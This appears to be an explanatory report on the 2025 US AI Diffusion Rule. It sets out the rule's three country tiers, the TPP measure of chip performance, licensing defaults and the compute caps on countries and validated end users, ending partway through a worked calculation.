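# The 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule: Country Tiers, Compute Caps and Their Use in Forecasting

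## What the rule was and the terms needed to read it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which commentators call the AI Diffusion Rule, was a US export regulation that governed other countries' access to advanced AI chips and the most advanced AI models. The bureau (BIS), which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, issued the rule in the last days of the Biden administration. Its officials wanted most countries to keep buying American chips, partly because foreign firms might find uses for AI that American firms would miss, and partly because US developers might need data centres abroad. They also wanted the largest chip clusters, those big enough to train frontier models, to be in countries they trusted, and they wanted developers to store the most advanced closed models abroad only under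 tight security. The rule therefore sorted countries into three tiers (listed partners, arms-embargoed countries, and everyone else) and capped the computing power that most buyers in the third and largest tier could obtain.

BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2025 and published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 15 January. Exporters had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, which it never enforced. But the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out, until BIS removed most of it on 19 November 2026.

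### How export licensing works

An American company that wants to export a sensitive product first checks the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a coded entry. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. For each entry, the regulations specify which destinations require a licence, which is BIS's permission for a specific transaction. The licence requirement continues to apply after the goods leave the United States, and the rule covered both reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers between holders within the same country.

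A licence exception lets a company skip the licence application if a sale meets conditions BIS has set in advance. The rule included one for manufacturing, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws. A company could send controlled chips to a private firm abroad for development, production or storage if the finished goods were bound for customers outside the arms-embargoed countries and the company kept a count of what entered and left each facility. Chips cross several borders before they are used, and without such an exception each crossing would have needed its own licence application.

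Where no exception fits, the seller applies for a licence and officials start from a published default. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless they find a reason to grant it. Officials can depart from either default, and the default can change with the size of the order. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, shows that both apply to most of the world: approval up to the cap and denial above it. Readers who don't know about these defaults can easily mistake "a licence requirement for the whole world", an accurate description of the rule, for a worldwide ban.

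The strictest default applied to Country Group D:5, the US export-control list of countries under a US arms embargo. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are on it. Hong Kong counts as part of China for these purposes, but Macau is not in the group, so the regulations name it separately each time. Cambodia was on the list in January 2025, but BIS removed it in 2026 to match a change at the State Department.

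Most factories that make advanced chips are outside the United States, above all in Taiwan, so controlling only goods that leave American ports would have had limited reach. The foreign direct product rule, an older rule that BIS adapted, extends US control to goods that foreign factories make with US technology. To come under US control, a foreign-made chip must match the description in the chip entries, and it must either be the direct product of listed US technology or software or come from a plant with a major component that is itself such a product. It must also meet a destination test. Until January 2025, the chip had to be going to one of a set of countries of concern or to a firm headquartered in an embargoed country. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced the list of countries with "worldwide".

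Nearly every advanced chip depends on some American software or tools, so on paper the change brought almost the entire world supply under BIS's licensing authority. Its control may be weaker in practice. The law firm Gibson Dunn judged that BIS's use of such rules had arguably far outgrown its ability to enforce them abroad. BIS kept the worldwide scope and the manufacturing exception when it deleted most of the rule, according to another law firm's alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

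### From controls on China to a worldwide rule

Chips became the point of control because the other ingredients of AI are hard to restrict. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made this argument a year before the rule. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy and share almost effortlessly, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one buyer can have at a time. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place, and they draw so much electricity that the site is difficult to hide. Officials can also count chips and add up their performance. A very small number of companies dominate the design of the chips, the lithography machines that print them and the factories that make them, so a government that can give orders to those companies can influence nearly everyone who depends on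 them. The paper also lists what could weaken this control, including better algorithms that need less computing, small specialised models with dangerous abilities, and smuggling.

In October 2022, BIS began to require a licence to send advanced chips, and certain equipment used to make them, to China. It reasoned that China's military and intelligence services would use them to design weapons, speed up military decisions and run mass surveillance, and that even a small number of chips could help.

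A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement from China to several dozen other countries that US regulations already treated as risky, with exemptions for close partners. It also required a licence for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever in the world the company took delivery. A Chinese firm could therefore no longer lawfully avoid the control by ordering through a subsidiary in an unrestricted country. Officials would presume denial for these companies and for the embargoed countries themselves, and approval for other buyers in the newly added countries.

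The 2025 rule went further and required a licence for every destination, for two reasons. The first was diversion, the movement of chips from an approved buyer or country to one that is not approved. BIS cited credible press and other public reports that Chinese companies were still buying chips through subsidiaries in places without controls, and argued that a universal requirement would let it see where the chips were, who had them and for what purpose. The second was the risk from large numbers of chips in any country. BIS had already addressed small numbers of chips in hostile hands, but a big enough cluster anywhere can train a frontier model, which could then reach a country of concern through theft or the owner's carelessness.

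The rule was a bigger change than BIS suggested by calling it "a logical extension" of the earlier controls. For most countries, it made restrictions depend on how much the buyer wanted rather than on who the buyer was and where. For example, a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent, which had bought chips without a licence in 2024, would have needed one for any large order once the rule applied.

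### Counting computing power

A control on quantity needs a unit, and the number of chips is a poor one because chips differ so much in power. BIS used total processing performance, or TPP, which the technical notes to the chip entry define as follows:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The 2 in the formula counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Chip makers usually count both in the speeds they advertise, so TPP is then the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but quicker to process. If a chip can work at several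 bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value among them.

The usual yardstick is the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the chip's main version. According to a footnote in its datasheet, that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data, and the speed is half as high without it. The regulatory definition uses the speed without sparsity, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by 8, the bit length of the operations, gives 15,832, or about 15,800 TPP.

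The 16-bit figures give the same TPP. The chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so 989.5 × 16 is also 15,832. Nvidia's advertised 16-bit speed is also 1,979, but that figure assumes sparsity, and multiplying it by 16 gives double the true TPP.

The rule's worldwide licence requirement applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which is less than a third of an H100's TPP. It also applied to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. This second test covers small chips with a lot of computing power for their size.

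Licence applicants add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, so a thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million TPP. Dividing a total by 15,800 converts it to H100-equivalents, the unit most analysts prefer because readers can picture it. Other chips can also be counted in H100-equivalents, and one version of the H100 counts as less than one. That version, Nvidia's H100 NVL, has a TPP of about 13,400 by the same arithmetic, so a thousand of them make only about 844 H100-equivalents.

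TPP measures the most a chip could calculate in theory. The useful work its owner gets from it also depends on memory, on the links between chips and on how many hours a day the machine is busy. The NVL, for example, has a lower TPP than the main version but more memory (94 gigabytes against 80), and it moves data in and out of that memory faster. For some work, such as answering users' questions with a large model, these advantages can matter more than peak arithmetic.

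### Model weights

The rule also controlled files containing the weights of AI models. An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input, and its weights are numbers that determine how strongly each operation counts. Before training, the weights and the model's output are close to meaningless. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using large amounts of data until the output is good. Most of the value lies in the finished weights, since the program around them is often public knowledge or fairly easy to reconstruct. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help or consent.

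The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The rule required a licence only for the closed weights of the most advanced models, which it identified by the amount of computing used to train them. It left open weights uncontrolled, in line with BIS's general practice. BIS was concerned about theft of closed weights because, unlike chips, which have to be physically moved, stolen weights can be copied and sent anywhere in the world at once. So the rule also set security conditions for the places where companies stored the weights.

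### What "diffusion" can mean

The word "diffusion" in the rule's title has at least three meanings, and a country can score high on one and low on another. It can refer to how much computing power the chips inside a country's borders provide, which models people there can use by downloading the weights or signing up for a service, or how many people and firms use AI and how much they do with it.

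BIS built its rule on the difference between these meanings. It controlled the physical location of large clusters and of advanced weights, but placed no new restrictions on apps or on application programming interfaces, which let other companies' software use a model. A country with hardly any advanced chips could therefore have had millions of people using the best American models every day. Conversely, a country can host chips that do work for users elsewhere. Gibson Dunn noted that organisations from the embargoed countries had increasingly turned to remote access, which means using chips in another country's data centre over a network. Those chips still count towards the host country's total.

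A claim that AI has "spread" to a country cannot be checked without an operational definition, which says what to observe and how to count it so that two people would classify the same case alike. For example, if a family's daughter is away at university for most of the year, one visitor might count four residents in the house and another three. A census avoids this disagreement by fixing a rule beforehand, such as counting everyone who slept in the house on a certain Sunday night. The rule may be a little arbitrary, but every census-taker who follows it will record the same number.

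TPP is an operational definition of this kind for a single chip. A definition for a whole country must also specify details such as the date of the count, whether it includes chips that belong to foreign companies, and whether a chip counts when BIS licenses it, when it ships or when someone switches it on. BIS's own allocation table, in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, lists each country's allowance for its installed base (the stock of chips in place) beside the TPP "licensed to date", but a licensed chip may not reach a data centre for months, or at all.

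## How a country or company was placed in a tier

A country's tier depended on two lists. The first is Supplement No. 5 to Part 740 of the export regulations, titled "Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries". Its paragraph (a) names the United States and the 18 partners that commentators call Tier 1. Twelve are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway and ten EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). The other six are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The second list is Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries, which together with Macau made up Tier 3. Every other country was in Tier 2, so the rule contains no list of Tier 2 countries, and BIS did not have to give a reason for putting any country there.

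BIS described three groups of destinations: those listed in paragraph (a), those in Country Group D:5 plus Macau, and all others. The word "tier" does not appear in its explanation of the rule or in the provisions that sort countries and buyers. The label came from outside commentary, including Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). It is convenient, but it suggests that every part of the rule used the same three groups, when some parts used only two. The manufacturing exception and a separate exception for small orders were open to buyers from any country outside Tier 3, so both treated Polish and French buyers alike.

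Tier 3 membership depended on Group D:5, and sources differ on which countries to include. Perkins Coie named 22 countries in the group and left out Myanmar, but *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes it. The group also changes for reasons unrelated to chips. BIS (2026) removed Cambodia because the United States had lifted its arms embargo on the country. If the AI Diffusion Rule had been in force, the removal would have automatically moved Cambodia into Tier 2. Tier 1 was not linked to another list, so BIS could add a country only by amending the supplement itself.

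### What each tier meant for a buyer

Tier 1 buyers could get chips without a licence if they signed a certificate. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, the buyer had to promise not to pass the chips to anyone located or headquartered outside Tier 1 without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to organisations from outside Tier 1 for training the most advanced closed models. The exporter had to send the certificate to BIS only when the buyer's chips added up to 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. Three days after issuing the rule, BIS limited the exception for some categories of chip to those designed by an approved or authorised company. A Tier 1 buyer that did not qualify could still apply for a licence, and officials would presume approval.

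BIS kept the existing controls on Tier 3, with a presumption of denial. For Tier 2, officials would presume approval until the chips licensed to a country reached its allocation of 790 million TPP. After that, they would apply what BIS called a "policy of denial", which Perkins Coie took to mean outright refusal. Once Portugal's allocation was full, the default for a Portuguese company would, under a literal reading, be stricter than for a Chinese one, which still faced only a presumption of denial. BIS may not have intended this difference, because its introduction to the rule described the policy for large quantities as a presumption of denial.

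### The headquarters test

BIS considered where a buyer was located, where it had its headquarters, and where its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, was headquartered. A buyer could use the Tier 1 exception only if all three places were in Tier 1. If any one was in Tier 3, the licence application faced a presumption of denial. An Irish company in Dublin with an Indian ultimate parent therefore needed a licence for a large order, and one with a Chinese ultimate parent could expect a refusal.

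The table shows how the rule treated large orders of data-centre chips. It assumes that a buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent are in the same tier.

| Location of the chips | Buyer from Tier 1 | Buyer from Tier 2 | Buyer from Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | No licence, if the buyer signs the certificate | Licence; presumption of approval | Licence; presumption of denial |
| Tier 2 | Licence; presumption of approval | Licence; presumption of approval up to the country allocation, then denial | Licence; presumption of denial |
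| Tier 3 | Licence; presumption of denial | Licence; presumption of denial | Licence; presumption of denial |

Where Tier 3 was not involved, buyers could also apply for advance approval as a validated end user. Tier 1 companies could seek universal status, a single approval covering data centres in many countries, while Tier 2 companies could seek only national status, which required a separate application for each country.

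**A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore** was located in Tier 2, but its parent put it in the right-hand column, so it could not use the small-order exception or become a validated end user. The only remaining route was a procedure for notifying BIS of exports of certain less powerful chips and of chips not designed or marketed for data centres. BIS had required a licence for such subsidiaries since 2023, so neither the rule nor its collapse changed their position, although the effect of the collapse was in doubt for a year. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that BIS had moved the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips into the new worldwide one. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the old one had gone too. Crowell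 & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the requirement still applied, wherever the subsidiary was. In the same guidance, BIS (2026) told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

A US cloud company placing chips in India could not use the Tier 1 exception, because the chips would be in Tier 2. It could apply for universal status or for individual licences. Two instructions in the regulations both seem to cover its licence applications. Officials should presume approval for companies headquartered in Tier 1, and they should apply the country allocation to chips going to a Tier 2 destination. In the rule's introduction, BIS tied the allocation to buyers headquartered outside Tier 1, which favours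 the American company. But BIS also planned to count everything licensed to a destination towards that country's allocation. If it had followed this literally, the American company's licensed chips would have used up part of India's allocation, leaving less for Indian companies.

The same two instructions also conflicted for an Indian company buying chips for use in Germany. The chips would be in Tier 1, which pointed to a presumption of approval, but the company's headquarters would be outside it, which pointed to an allocation. BIS counted chips by destination and Germany did not otherwise have a limit, so it is hard to see which allocation would have applied. Perkins Coie applied the Tier 1 instruction first and kept the allocation for "all other exports". The heading of the allocation provision, which refers to "all other destinations", supports that reading. On that reading, the Indian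 company would have needed a licence that a German competitor did not, but it could have expected to get it.

**Companies in the European Union.** Ten of the EU's 27 members were in Tier 1, and the other 17, including Austria, Portugal, Poland and the Baltic states, were in Tier 2. A French company needed no licence to fill a data centre in Lyon with chips, but it needed BIS's permission to move some of them to its own site in Warsaw, because it had promised in its certificate not to send them outside Tier 1. A Polish company was subject to Poland's allocation at home and needed a licence for a large order in Lyon. Goods normally move between EU countries without export formalities, so Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, described the rule as fracturing the EU's internal market.

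### The assurances list

The rule gave Tier 2 governments one way to improve their country's position. If a government assured the United States that it would protect advanced chips in line with US security interests, BIS could add the country to paragraph (b) of Supplement No. 5 and raise its allocation by up to 100%. To help start this process, an exporter that wanted to exceed a country's allocation was supposed to say so in its licence application and give contact details for suitable officials in the foreign government.

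BIS published paragraph (b) with a heading but listed no countries under it. The paragraph still listed none in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), which was last checked at the end of July, more than two months after Commerce announced the rescission.

A country in paragraph (b) would have remained in Tier 2, so its companies would still have failed the headquarters test for the Tier 1 exception, and exporters would still have needed licences for large orders. Goujon and colleagues noted that the rule set out no path from Tier 2 to Tier 1. BIS could have amended paragraph (a) at any time, but it did not say what a government would have to do to be added, so a country that wanted to reach Tier 1 by tightening its export controls could not know what changes would be enough.

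Government assurances also affected companies seeking national validated status, but BIS was inconsistent about whether they were required. In one provision, it wrote that the US government "may" seek assurances before granting the status. In another, it made companies from Tier 2 eligible only if their government had an arrangement with the United States, and warned that they could lose the status if either side ended the arrangement. CSIS wrote that applicants were "strongly encouraged" to secure the assurance first. Under the stricter provision, a Swiss data centre could have met every security standard and still been ineligible because Switzerland had no such arrangement with the United States.

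### How the 18 partners were chosen

BIS gave two criteria for Tier 1. The government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in desirable ways. In the part on chips, BIS described these as uses that advanced the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. In the part of the same document on model weights, it described them as uses with significant economic benefits. A country with a booming AI industry and an independent foreign policy might meet the second description but not the first.

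BIS published the list of 18 countries but no scores, thresholds or findings about individual countries, so people outside the government cannot be sure that applying the criteria would produce the same list.

Analysts therefore tried to infer the criteria from the list. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, identified three kinds of country: the United States' four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand); countries important to the AI supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands; and close NATO allies. CSIS grouped the countries in nearly the same way, but added that the United States seemed to have applied a second, unofficial criterion by leaving out allies whose export controls or enforcement it did not trust.

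The third group is harder to recognise without the list than the first two, because membership depends largely on what counts as "close". Of NATO's 32 members, 19 were in Tier 2, including Portugal and Greece. Ireland was in Tier 1 although it is not a NATO member, and CSIS could include it only under the looser heading "Close Western/NATO allies".

An earlier list provides a rough check on whether Tier 1 was chosen for export controls. In December 2024, six weeks before the rule, BIS exempted 33 countries from certain licence requirements for chipmaking equipment. Goujon and colleagues described the exempted countries as partners, and wrote that South Korea and Singapore would face the restrictions unless they aligned their own controls with those of the United States. A list of governments with trusted export controls should have looked much like the exemption list, but Tier 1 matched it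 only in part. Sixteen of the 18 Tier 1 partners were exempt, but so were 17 countries that BIS then put in Tier 2. The other two Tier 1 partners, South Korea and Taiwan, were not exempt.

The comparison has limits. A government may be good at licensing a few large machines made by well-known companies and bad at noticing when a trader resells a crate of chips. Still, it makes some explanations for particular countries more convincing than others:

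- **Poland** belonged to NATO and the EU and was on the equipment list. CSIS suggested that officials saw Eastern European partners as diversion risks, which would explain the placement, but BIS published no evidence that chips were more likely to leak from Poland than from Spain.
- **Switzerland** was also on the equipment list. CSIS pointed to its tradition of neutrality, but Ireland is militarily neutral too.
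- **Israel** has close security ties with the United States and a large technology industry. It was outside NATO and Five Eyes, however, and was not on the equipment list, so its placement is consistent with the analysts' account even though many readers found it surprising.
- **Singapore** fits the official criterion best. It was not on the equipment list, and CSIS included Southeast Asia among the regions that officials considered diversion risks. The same absence from the equipment list did not keep out South Korea or Taiwan, presumably because the United States depends on their chip factories.
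- **The United Arab Emirates** was a major investor in AI but, as CSIS put it, outside the Western intelligence-sharing orbit. A later decision suggests that officials kept their trust in the country separate from their trust in particular buyers. In July 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved the UAE into a more favoured country group for export controls in general, yet kept the licence requirement for advanced chips except for government agencies and named or approved companies.

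The most plausible account is that officials began with the closest intelligence and military allies, added the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, and then left out allies whose enforcement they doubted. These principles fit most of the list, but an analyst who had only them could not have predicted that Italy was in and Portugal was out.

### Objections and replies

The European Commission objected on 13 January 2025, the day BIS issued the rule, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission concerned about restrictions announced by Joe Biden*. In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the two complained that the measures restricted some member states and their companies. They argued that letting the whole EU buy US chips without limits would benefit US security and trade, and called the EU an economic opportunity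 and "not a security risk". Virkkunen used almost the same words in June 2026, after Anthropic cut off access to two of its models to comply with a different US order, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

The day after the rule came out, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) complained more directly about unequal treatment. It said BIS had divided EU members from one another and NATO allies from one another, and risked straining a partnership that both sides depended on for their security. It raised its concerns again in the formal consultation on 12 May, one day before Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule.

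CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel "bitterly" slighted after strongly supporting US security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It worried more about how Tier 2 countries would respond. Governments that had accepted American controls on China might now see that the United States could use the same powers against them, and a group of them might build AI systems good enough to reduce their dependence on the United States. Chinese developers, who were already giving away capable models, would be well placed to help.

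BIS wrote in the rule that exporting advanced models, or the means to make them, carried some risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer was approved and the country was an ally with strong export controls. On this view, placing a country in Tier 2 did not imply that it was disloyal. This argument supports requiring licences everywhere, but it is a weaker defence of the line between the tiers. To defend that line, BIS needed to show that the risk was greater in a Tier 2 country such as Poland than in a Tier 1 country such as Spain, and it offered no comparison.

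Defenders of the rule also argued that it would affect few countries, because most of the world's AI data centres were already in Tier 1. According to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, the United States had over half of the capacity and Tier 1 as a whole had more than three-quarters. CSIS accepted the figures but thought that the defenders overlooked the countries with the most to lose. Malaysia was on course to become the third-largest data-centre country by 2026, and India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE had all built plans around access to more computing power. CSIS also thought that telling a country it was unlikely to lead in AI was very different from forbidding it to try. The rule would have done less immediate harm to a country with few plans for large data centres. But the EU's complaint was that the tiers divided its single market, and this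 would have been true even if no country had come near its cap.

Tier 2 left some buyers worse off than before, but not all of them. Polish and Swiss companies lost out because they had been able to buy advanced chips without a licence. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had already needed a licence for any purchase. CSIS pointed out that the rule would let these buyers purchase small quantities without a licence and give them a published allowance for more, and it expected the UAE to welcome the clarity.

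After the Trump administration dropped the rule, all 27 EU members were again treated alike, but the United States still wanted assurances about where the chips would end up. Asia Business Daily's *EU Appears to Agree with US to Block AI Chip Transfers* describes a joint statement of August 2025 in which the EU said it would buy $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt US security standards to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The Commission thus gave much the same kind of assurance on behalf of all EU members that BIS had wanted from individual Tier 2 governments.

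## How the compute caps worked

The AI Diffusion Rule limited computing power in four ways. A country allocation capped the chips that ordinary buyers in each Tier 2 country could get under licence, and a small-order exception let each buyer get a set amount per year without one. The other two limits applied to validated end users, the data-centre owners that BIS approved in advance. A company with national status had an allowance that grew over time in one country, while a company with universal status had to keep set percentages of its chips in certain places.

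| Limit | What it applied to | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country allocation | One Tier 2 country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | About 50,000 |
| Small-order exception | One buyer, each calendar year | 26.9 million | About 1,700 |
| National validated end user | One company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
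| Universal validated end user | One company worldwide | At most 25% of its total outside Tier 1 and 7% in any one country there; for US companies, at least 50% in the United States | Depends on the company's size |

### The country allocation

Every Tier 2 country had the same allocation for its buyers to share, whether it was as large as India or as small as Malta. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the amount as 50,000 advanced chips per country, or 100,000 if the country's government signed an agreement with the United States. CSIS estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.25 billion.

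The allocation covered all three years, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until after 2027 for more. BIS set no amounts for later years but planned to review allocations annually with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

BIS did not say how buyers within a country should share the allocation. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) pointed out that one cloud company could use up a country's allocation with a single cluster of about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. A hospital group or university that applied later would have faced a policy of denial for anything bigger than a small order.

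The Bureau of Industry and Security said it set the allocations to limit diversion and to encourage companies to qualify for validated status. A company that found the allocation too small was therefore supposed to accept the security conditions that came with a larger allowance.

### What counted against a country

In the text that AGORA reproduces, BIS planned to add up the TPP of all the chips it had licensed to a country since the start of 2025, excluding chips exported before then. It described the allocation as a "cumulative installed base", so 790 million was a limit on the running total rather than an annual allowance.

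BIS described the count less consistently outside the text of the regulation. In its introduction to the rule, it wrote that it would total the chips licensed "in a given calendar year", which suggests a yearly reset. It also wrote there that counting would begin on 13 January, the day the rule took effect, but on its website it gave the date as 1 January. The regulation carries more legal weight than the introduction, so a running total from the start of 2025 is the better reading.

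The early start date created a problem because a sale to a country such as Poland needed no licence until exporters had to comply in May. BIS would have had no licences to count for sales before then. Patel and colleagues said it was unclear how companies would report these shipments, and suggested that a buyer might report them all at once when it next needed BIS's permission.

To stop companies from reserving part of an allocation for chips they might never buy, BIS required a purchase order or an equivalent contract with each application. It planned to limit the licence to the quantity ordered and would generally let it expire after a year. A chip stopped counting toward the total if its owner lost it, broke it, moved it elsewhere or resold it. The rule required a licence for transfers within a country, and the small-order exception did not cover them, so a chip resold in the same country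 would presumably have been added back to the total under the new owner's licence.

Many chips did not count toward the caps. Goujon and colleagues noted that chips below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, were exempt. Patel and colleagues noted another exception, for powerful gaming chips, which sellers could ship to Tier 2 without notifying BIS. The caps also excluded chips passing through a factory or warehouse under the manufacturing exception, small orders and, most importantly, the chips of validated end users.

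BIS used a hypothetical company, ABC, to explain how it would treat validated users. Until ABC gained validated status, all the TPP that BIS licensed to it would count against the host country's allowance. Once ABC gained national validated status, it would no longer need licences and would have its own allowance, separate from the country's. BIS did not explain whether the chips ABC had already received under licence would then stop counting against the country's allowance.

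### Small orders

The small-order exception let a buyer outside Tier 3 receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

The buyer had to certify that it had not already reached the limit that year, counting purchases from every seller. The seller had to send BIS a copy of the certificate within 30 days of shipping and notify BIS in advance of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. It also had to sell directly to the buyer, not through a distributor.

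The limit depended on who counted as one buyer, which BIS defined in two ways. Its introduction to the rule defined the buyer as the entity that owned the chips, but the regulation itself used the "ultimate parent entity". A conglomerate with ten subsidiaries might have had ten allowances under the first definition but would have had only one under the second.

The per-buyer limit reset each January, unlike the country allocation. Over three years, one buyer could receive chips totaling 80.7 million TPP, or about 5,100 H100s. Ten unrelated buyers could together receive 807 million TPP, more than the entire country allocation, and none of it would count against that allocation.

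Patel and colleagues called the exception a loophole. They thought many smugglers already dealt in small quantities and could continue, though with more of a paper trail. They also expected Chinese companies to hide behind networks of shell companies, as they said Huawei had done with other chips and chipmaking tools. The regulation's definition of a buyer would have put commonly owned shell companies under one limit, but only if BIS discovered who owned them.

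Oracle, an American cloud company, had the opposite complaint. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, a post about a draft of the rule, Oracle executive Glueck (2025) called the exception "almost meaningless" because it allowed too few chips for even harmless cloud work. The two complaints are compatible because 1,700 H100s, which cost over $40 million at CSIS's prices, are a large purchase for a smuggler or a hospital but a small one for a cloud provider.

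### National validated end users

A company with national status could build up its stock of chips in one country according to a published schedule:

| Period | Maximum installed base (million TPP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
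| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all quarters | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These are totals, so a company that already had 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add 20,000 in the following quarter, not 120,000. BIS excluded chips exported before 2025 from the country allocation but made no such exclusion for the company totals, so a company's older chips seem to have counted towards its own allowance.

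BIS based the schedule on the clusters needed to train the largest AI models and on how fast it expected them to grow. It aimed to keep each national user about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models. Every figure in the schedule is a round number of chips multiplied by exactly 15,825, so officials probably chose the number of H100s first and then converted it to TPP.

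The allowance was per company and per country, so a company with national status in three countries would have had three allowances. Several companies could also hold national status in the same country, each with a full allowance, and BIS set no limit on how many. The Carnegie Endowment cited the Emirati technology company G42 as a firm that could use national status to go well beyond the country allocation.

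National status was open to companies from both Tier 1 and Tier 2. An American company that wanted a large site in one Tier 2 country could therefore have applied for national status instead of universal status.

### Universal validated end users

BIS set the limits on universal users as shares of a company's total AI computing power, which it measured by adding up the TPP of all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

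For example, an American company with chips equivalent to a million H100s could place at most 250,000 of them outside Tier 1, with at most 70,000 in any one of those countries. It also had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. A Japanese company with the same amount of compute faced the same two caps but didn't have to keep any minimum share in the United States.

Because these limits were percentages of a company's total, adding chips in Texas raised the number it could place in Malaysia. A company at the 7% limit in one country had to add about 13 chips elsewhere for each extra chip it placed there. At the 25% limit, it had to add three chips in Tier 1 for each one it added outside Tier 1.

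The White House expected 7% of a company's total to amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips". This could be true only of very large companies, since a company would need almost 2.9 million chips for 7% to reach 200,000.

In a later post, *America Last*, Glueck (2025) divided the 25% limit by the 7% limit to get 3.57. He concluded that the limits effectively shrank 143 Tier 2 countries to three and a half, and that most countries stood to receive no chips from universal users. But 3.57 is only the number of countries in which a company could reach the 7% limit. The same company could have put 1% of its chips in each of 25 countries. The objection is stronger for very large sites, because a company with several of them could use up its 25% in only a few countries.

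### How much compute one Tier 2 country could have had

The most computing power that a Tier 2 country could have under the rule was the sum of several amounts:

Ceiling = country allocation + bonus for government assurances + allowance of each national user + 7% of each universal user's total + small orders + earlier stock

The earlier stock includes only chips that arrived before 2025 and belong to companies without validated status. Validated companies' older chips already count toward those companies' own limits, so including them here would count them twice.

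Suppose a Tier 2 country has given the assurances Washington wanted and has received the full bonus. By the end of 2027, two companies have national status there. Three universal users also operate there, with worldwide compute totals equivalent to 4 million, 3 million and 2 million H100s. Twenty other organisations have used the small-order exception in full every year, and the country has an earlier stock equivalent to 10,000 H100s.

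| Source of computing power | Calculation | Million TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country allocation | Fixed | 790 | 50,000 |
| Assurance bonus | 100% of the allocation | 790 | 50,000 |
| National users | 2 × 5,064 million TPP | 10,128 | 640,000 |
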